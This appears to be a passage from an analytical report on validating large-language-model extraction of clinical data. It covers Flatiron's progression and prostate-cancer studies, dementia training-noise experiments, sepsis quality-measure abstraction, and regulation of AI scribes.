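Suppose the model records pneumonia in 22% of 10,000 patients. In a random sample of 500, experts find 100 cases. The model misses 10 of these and adds 22 false ones, so it records 112. Its rate in the sample is therefore 2.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 22% gives a corrected estimate of 19.6%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. Using only the 500 hand-checked records would give a margin of about 3.5 points, and researchers would need around 1,100 such records to match the combined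 method.

Both methods are good reasons not to check every record in a research dataset, but they still require people to extract findings from a random sample of records without seeing the model's answers. A sample of flagged values won't work, because the model's error rate is higher on those values than on the rest.

### When errors create an effect

Extraction errors can also create a false difference between two groups when the model makes more mistakes in one than in the other. In the Sydney study of people who inject drugs, the model missed far more of the older patients. If injecting were equally common in both age groups, the model's labels would make it look about 1.65 times as common among patients under 52.

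The correction formula still works if researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. This multiplies the number of records people must check, and researchers first have to suspect that the groups differ. For example, patients on one drug may have longer notes, which give the model more chances to record something false.

Errors in a background variable can do similar damage. Suppose a new inhaler has no effect on lung disease, but 60% of the people who use it smoke, compared with 20% of those who don't. The disease affects 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. Researchers would normally handle this by comparing inhaler users with non-users separately among smokers and non-smokers. But if the model records a fifth of the smokers as "never", because its schema has no "not stated" option, the group of supposed non-smokers contains smokers too, and more of them use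 the inhaler:

| Recorded as never having smoked | Inhaler users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who really smoke | 23% | 5% |
| Share who get the disease | 8.5% | 5.7% |

Among patients recorded as never having smoked, the harmless inhaler appears to raise the risk by 48%. So researchers can't assume that extraction errors only make a real effect look smaller.

### Flatiron's progression study

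The best evidence for the fourth claim comes from cancer research at Flatiron Health. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) compared a model with expert abstractors at finding and dating each time a patient's cancer got worse, across 14 types of cancer. It then used the results to estimate progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer getting worse.

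This test is demanding because progression has no field of its own in the record and notes may contradict each other about it. Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, reports that Flatiron's older language software had repeatedly failed on progression dates. The new system used a version of Claude, prompted with rules the company had developed for its abstractors over ten years. It counted a progression only if a treating clinician had confirmed it.

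According to a press release from Flatiron Health, the model's F1 scores were similar to the abstractors', and the two sets of survival estimates were nearly identical. The researchers scored both the model and the abstractors against a separate set of human answers, so an abstractor's mistake didn't automatically count against the model. The company's summary of the study gives no figures, so readers can't judge how close the estimates were.

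Survival estimates can also match when many individual records are wrong. If the model dates one patient's progression a month early and another's a month late, the errors largely cancel out. Progression-free survival also ends when a patient dies. If both datasets took dates of death from the same source, that part of the estimate would match however well the model read the notes.

The model did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer. In these patients, it sometimes treated the tests that first established advanced cancer as evidence that the cancer had later progressed. These errors probably don't cancel each other out, because they tend to date progression too early. The result for all 14 cancers is therefore less reassuring for a researcher who studies only melanoma.

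### What the VALID framework tests

VALID is Flatiron's name for the validation method that Estevez and colleagues proposed. Cohen explains why the company uses all three of its parts: comparison with human abstractors, software checks and replication of known results. A date that is wrong by a few days may count as correct in the comparison with abstractors but put a patient's treatment before the diagnosis, which software checks can catch. Data that pass both tests can still give a wrong answer about survival on a particular drug, for example, because the model may be less accurate for patients who take it. Replication tests for this by repeating an analysis in the group the researchers want to study.

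Ward, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied VALID to 373,524 patients with prostate cancer in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer … Dataset*. In the first part, two abstractors each extracted data from test sets of 349 to 500 patients. The model's F1 was about 2% lower than the abstractors' for the diagnosis of cancer and of its spread, and 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. In the second part, the model's data had a 3.3% higher share of patients who had more than one course of treatment at an earlier stage of the disease.

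For the third part, they compared median survival in two groups of patients whose cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone treatment. The figures are in months, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Treatment | Model's data | Abstractors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Newer hormone-blocking drug, first course | 25.3 (24.9–25.8) | 24.4 (23.7–25.1) |
| PARP inhibitor, second course | 15.8 (13.9–17.2) | 15.9 (14.5–17.8) |

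Ward and colleagues call these results similar, and for most purposes they are. But judging by the intervals, the gap of 0.9 months in the first row is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. It may come from extraction errors or from differences between the patients in the two datasets. A gap like this would matter in a comparison of two drugs if it affected only one of them. In the second row, the medians are almost the same, but the intervals are wide enough that the real difference could be about two months.

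Flatiron has also tested whether model-extracted data lead to the same conclusions about inequality as abstractors' data. In *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, Mbah, Ho and colleagues (2025) studied women with a common type of advanced breast cancer, 25,055 in the model's dataset and 8,530 in the abstractors'. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

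| Comparison | Model's data | Abstractors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Death, Black and White patients | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Death, mostly Black neighbourhoods | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| Death, rural areas | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Death, highest and lowest income | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Biomarker testing, most and least affluent areas | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Biomarker testing, Black and White patients | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Only three of the six ratios in the model's column are closer to 1 than in the other dataset, whereas all six would be if errors had weakened every comparison. Every difference is well within the margin of error, and a researcher would draw the same conclusions from either dataset. But the model probably had little influence on some of these ratios, because hospitals usually record a patient's race and address in structured fields. The results are weaker evidence about studies in which the model has to extract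 both the possible cause and the outcome.

The company did find that a model looking for breast cancer diagnoses had lower recall for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 50 to 64, and higher recall for Black patients than for White patients (Estevez, Mbah and Sheikh, 2025, *Fairness by design*). Survival estimates were still consistent with those from human abstraction. A better prompt can't recover a diagnosis that is missing from the notes, and Cohen suggested to Borfitz that some older patients' usual clinics have incomplete notes because the patients spend the winter in another state and see a doctor there.

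All of these studies come from employees of a company that supplies the data, and most are available only as conference abstracts or summaries. The model may also make the same errors as the abstractors, since Flatiron prompts it to follow their rules and Cohen says it generally struggles with the same cases as people do. If both misread a certain kind of note, their results will agree closely but be wrong. The studies are therefore better evidence that a model can replace Flatiron's abstractors than that data from either gives the true survival time.

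Some independent evidence comes from invented records. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model extracted data from artificial letters about 80 leukaemia patients with 99.7% accuracy, and the resulting survival curves were nearly identical to the true ones. The researchers also added a typing error, a contradiction or ambiguity, and a gap to each of 40 letters. The typing errors had no effect, but the contradictions and especially the gaps lowered accuracy substantially. Real records contain many of both, so a good result on clean letters may not carry over to them.

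VALID also relies on people. Flatiron doesn't manually check each of the 373,524 prostate cancer records, but two trained abstractors read every record in the test sets. This supports skipping record-by-record review in research on large groups, provided that people check a sample for each field and for each group being compared.

### Errors in training data

Researchers also use extracted data to train other models. In *Dementia-R1*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict dementia from the notes of patients at a Korean hospital. In the first stage of training, the model learned to predict a patient's next score on three dementia scales, and in the second, whether the patient would have dementia. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, extracted the scores for the first stage.

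A clinician checked the extraction in 600 notes, one scale per note, and found 11 errors (1.8%):

| Error | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 3 | The note named the test but gave no score |
| Omission | 4 | The score was outside the part of the note that the software searched |
| Mis-recording | 4 | The model took an abbreviation to mean a different scale |

The last kind arose because "GDS" can mean the Global Deterioration Scale, which measures dementia, or the Geriatric Depression Scale. In an earlier round of the audit, the model read "8 / 30 secs", the result of a word test, as a score of 30 on the MMSE dementia test. That is the highest possible score, so the error made the patient look healthy.

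Kim and colleagues consider these errors random, with no consistent direction. Eleven errors are too few to show that, and two of the examples suggest otherwise. A model that misreads "GDS" once will probably misread it again in similar notes, and confusing a 30-second time limit with a score will always give the top mark. Only one clinician did the audit, so it is unknown whether a second would have found the same errors.

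The researchers then tested whether errors would matter by corrupting the scores in a set of 1,000 training examples. They evaluated the final model by its AUROC, the chance that it predicts a higher risk for a random patient with dementia than for a random patient without it.

| Share of scores corrupted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.795 |
| 30% | 0.793 |
| 50% | 0.793 |
| 70% | 0.790 |

Even with 70% of the scores wrong, AUROC fell by less than half a percentage point. The training method can partly explain this. The model makes eight predictions for each example and learns from the difference between the better and worse ones. If the recorded score is implausible, all eight usually miss it, so there is no difference to learn from and the example has no effect.

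This result supports the fourth claim only in a special case. The corrupted scores were used only in the first stage of training, and the researchers left the dementia labels in the second stage unchanged. Errors in those labels would have taught the model to make wrong predictions.

The first stage may also have contributed little in this test. In the paper's main results, a model that skipped the first stage had an AUROC of 0.799, about the same as the 0.795 in this test when no scores were corrupted. The full first stage, with far more examples, raised AUROC to 0.840. If 1,000 correct scores gave the model almost no benefit, corrupting them could not do much harm. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, but a test with the full set of scores would be more convincing.

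### Hospital quality scores

SEP-1 is the sepsis measure that affects US hospitals' Medicare payments. An abstractor follows a 63-step process to decide whether a patient's care passed, failed or fell outside the measure. Care passes only if staff did everything required, so one wrong finding can change the result. But if care failed one requirement, an error about another has no effect on the result.

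In *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024) tested SOLAR 10.7B, a small model that is now long out of date, on 100 cases that the University of California, San Diego had already reported. Software took laboratory results and similar data from structured fields, and the model answered questions that required reading the notes.

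The system put 90 of the 100 cases in the same category as the human abstractors (kappa 0.82). A physician who chairs the health system's sepsis committee reviewed the other ten and judged the system more accurate in four. In two cases, the abstractors had overlooked a clearly documented suspicion of infection, which changed the official start time of the sepsis. The model's errors included treating palliative radiotherapy as a decision to give comfort care only. Patients who receive only comfort care don't count towards the measure, so this error can remove a patient from the hospital's score without anyone recording a failure.

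If the physician was right and the agreed cases were correct, the abstractors made four errors and the system made about six. The physician rechecked only a random tenth of the agreed cases and found no errors, which is little evidence about the rest. Even so, the human process that the system would replace does not look very reliable. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier study in which three reviewers, judging whether care had passed, had a kappa of 0.39 and agreed on the start time in 36% of cases.

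Chance can affect a single hospital's score as much as extraction errors do. The system counted 39 patients who qualified for the measure and 19 who passed, a score of 48.7% (95% confidence interval 32% to 65%). Six errors among the 39 would move the score by about 15 percentage points if all went in the same direction, and by much less if they partly cancelled. With so few patients, the score would be very uncertain even without the errors.

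This would change if hospitals used models to score every sepsis patient, as Boussina and colleagues propose. With 2,000 patients, the margin of error from chance would be only about 2 percentage points, but a repeated extraction fault would distort the score as much as before. If two hospitals used different models, part of the difference between their scores could come from the software. A hospital has more reason to look for errors that lower its score than errors that raise it, so someone other than the hospital should check a sample that includes patients the model excluded.

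The same group later ran a randomised trial with 66 emergency physicians and 301 patients, reported in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026). Half of the physicians received prompt feedback on their sepsis cases, based on a model's reading of the records. The others received the usual feedback on a small sample of cases months later. Care met the measure for 82.9% of patients in the prompt-feedback group and 70.1% in the usual-feedback group.

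The trial shows that fast extraction can be useful, but not that hospitals can use it unchecked. Three experts took part in reviewing every case that counted towards the measure, and this review decided whether care had passed. The model agreed with the experts 92% of the time, so without them about 24 of the 301 patients might have had a different result. The health system has also replaced its outside abstraction contractor with a model for official SEP-1 reporting, and that workflow still involves a person.

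The higher score may not mean that patients got better care, because even perfect extraction would measure only the care recorded in the notes. The largest improvement was in meeting a requirement to give a set amount of fluid, which a doctor can also satisfy by documenting a good reason to give less. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect better documentation. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths.

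### One patient's record

Extraction errors that cancel out in a study's totals can still harm individual patients. If a model misses one patient's penicillin allergy and wrongly records one for another, the total number of allergies in the database is still right. But the first patient could be given penicillin, which is dangerous for them, and the second could be denied it when it would be a good treatment.

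An extraction error that barely changes an average can still affect a patient's care. If the model recorded the growing nodule in the example report at its old size of 9 mm, the average nodule size among 10,000 patients would fall by 0.0005 mm, which no researcher would notice. But a clinic that used the data to find growing nodules would see no growth in this patient, and might not arrange the PET-CT that the radiologist advised.

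Some uses have a safeguard against false positives but none against omissions. Suppose a hospital has a model search its records for patients who qualify for a cancer trial. Before offering places, staff will read the record of each patient the model lists and remove anyone who doesn't qualify, but nobody will check the patients it left out. High precision saves staff time, but an eligible patient's chance of being considered depends on recall.

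Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, review studies of AI in hospital paperwork and find that its output can be good on average and still contain serious errors. In one pilot of an AI scribe, 11.5% of 356 notes contained a hallucination and 18% an omission. About 5% of the notes, or 19 patients, had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. Clinicians changed only 9% of the text in the median note, so the amount of editing alone might suggest that the drafts needed little attention.

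Wang and Wang propose that hospitals set "stop rules" for such systems. If a serious error reached a patient's record uncorrected, or staff bypassed the required review, the hospital would suspend the system and investigate, however much time the system saved on average. They admit that nobody has tested this scheme. Hospitals would judge dangerous errors separately from average quality, which is the scheme's main advantage. Its weakness is that a hospital has to discover the error first, and missed findings may go unnoticed for years.

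The case for human review is strongest where someone will act on an extracted value without reading the source again, as with allergies, current medicines and findings that need follow-up. A person doesn't have to check every value in every patient's chart, because some errors, such as a wrong entry for a healed rib fracture, will rarely affect treatment.

### What the rules ask of people

The rules for research mostly require companies to validate their methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs can be sold, and companies can support their applications with data from health records. The FDA's 2024 guidance, *Real-World Data*, covers the use of such data. According to an industry summary, *Real-World Data: FDA's final Guidance on the Use of eHRs in Clinical Studies*, a company that extracts data with AI should state the algorithm's assumptions and settings,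 the data used to build it, whether experts provided input and review, and its validation results. Another summary, on JD Supra, adds that the FDA encourages companies to submit their study protocol and statistical plan before they begin.

The passage on AI calls for a measure of how well the method works, but not for a person to confirm each extracted value. That is consistent with the arithmetic of misclassification, since researchers can correct a result when they have measured the error rate well. Submitting the plan in advance also helps, because a company that had already seen the results could choose the prompt that favours its drug.

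Disease registries designed their procedures for human abstractors. The cardiac registries use double abstraction, which would expose few errors if the same model supplied both answers. A registry that accepts data from a model would therefore need a person as the second abstractor, at least for a sample of cases.

In care, the duty falls on the individual clinician. There seems to be little official guidance specifically on extraction, but health authorities have written about AI scribes, which raise a similar problem. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents in English from regulators, governments and health services. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written clinical notes, including NHS England's guidance of April 2025. The rest covered related matters such as privacy, medical devices and professional duties.

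These documents generally treat an AI-written note as a draft until a clinician has reviewed and approved it. The clinician is then accountable for its contents. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the safety of the arrangement depends on the review, but the documents don't specify how thorough it must be, how much time the clinician should have, or what help the clinician needs to notice an omission. Hospitals and suppliers also have duties, such as preparing safety assessments, but these don't help a clinician find an error in a particular note.

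Atiku studied what the documents require rather than what clinicians do, so the analysis can't show that the duty is impossible to meet. Other evidence suggests people often don't meet it. Staff at the Romanian hospital said they checked about 70% of AI outputs line by line. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends three minutes checking each note would need an extra hour a day, which may be more time than the scribe saved.

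The duty is even harder to meet for data extracted from a whole record. In the inflammatory bowel disease study, a reviewer would have needed four to five hours per patient to rule out omissions. Holding that reviewer responsible for every omission would assign blame without preventing many errors.

Atiku recommends that authorities define a reasonable standard of checking and that employers set aside time for it. For extraction, a workable standard could name the fields a person must confirm and the documents they must read to do so. The hospital would have to measure the errors in all other fields. It would also have to record which values a person had confirmed, because data are often reused for other purposes. A smoking status that was accurate enough for a study of 10,000 patients may later appear in one patient's chart, where a doctor could reasonably assume that somebody had checked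 it.
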